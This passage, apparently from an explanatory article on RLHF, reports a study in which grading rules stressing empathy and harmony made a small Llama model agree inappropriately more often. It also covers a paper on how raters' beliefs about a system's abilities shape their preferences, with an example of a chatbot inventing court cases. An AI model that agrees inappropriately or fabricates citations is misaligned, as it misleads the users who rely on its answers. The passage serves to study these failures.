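Grading instructions can also worsen the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading rules for an AI rater that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, and others that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often under the first set of rules. The researchers had picked values that were likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random moved the results in both directions.

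What raters believe about an AI system also affects their votes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who assumes that the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road, but a car that learns from this vote and drives imperfectly may go over the edge. The paper also reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about the system's abilities significantly changed their preferences. A developer could similarly warn raters that a chatbot often invents court cases. The warning might lead more of them to doubt the false citation in the lease example, but it could also make them reject genuine citations, so the developer would need to test it on both kinds.
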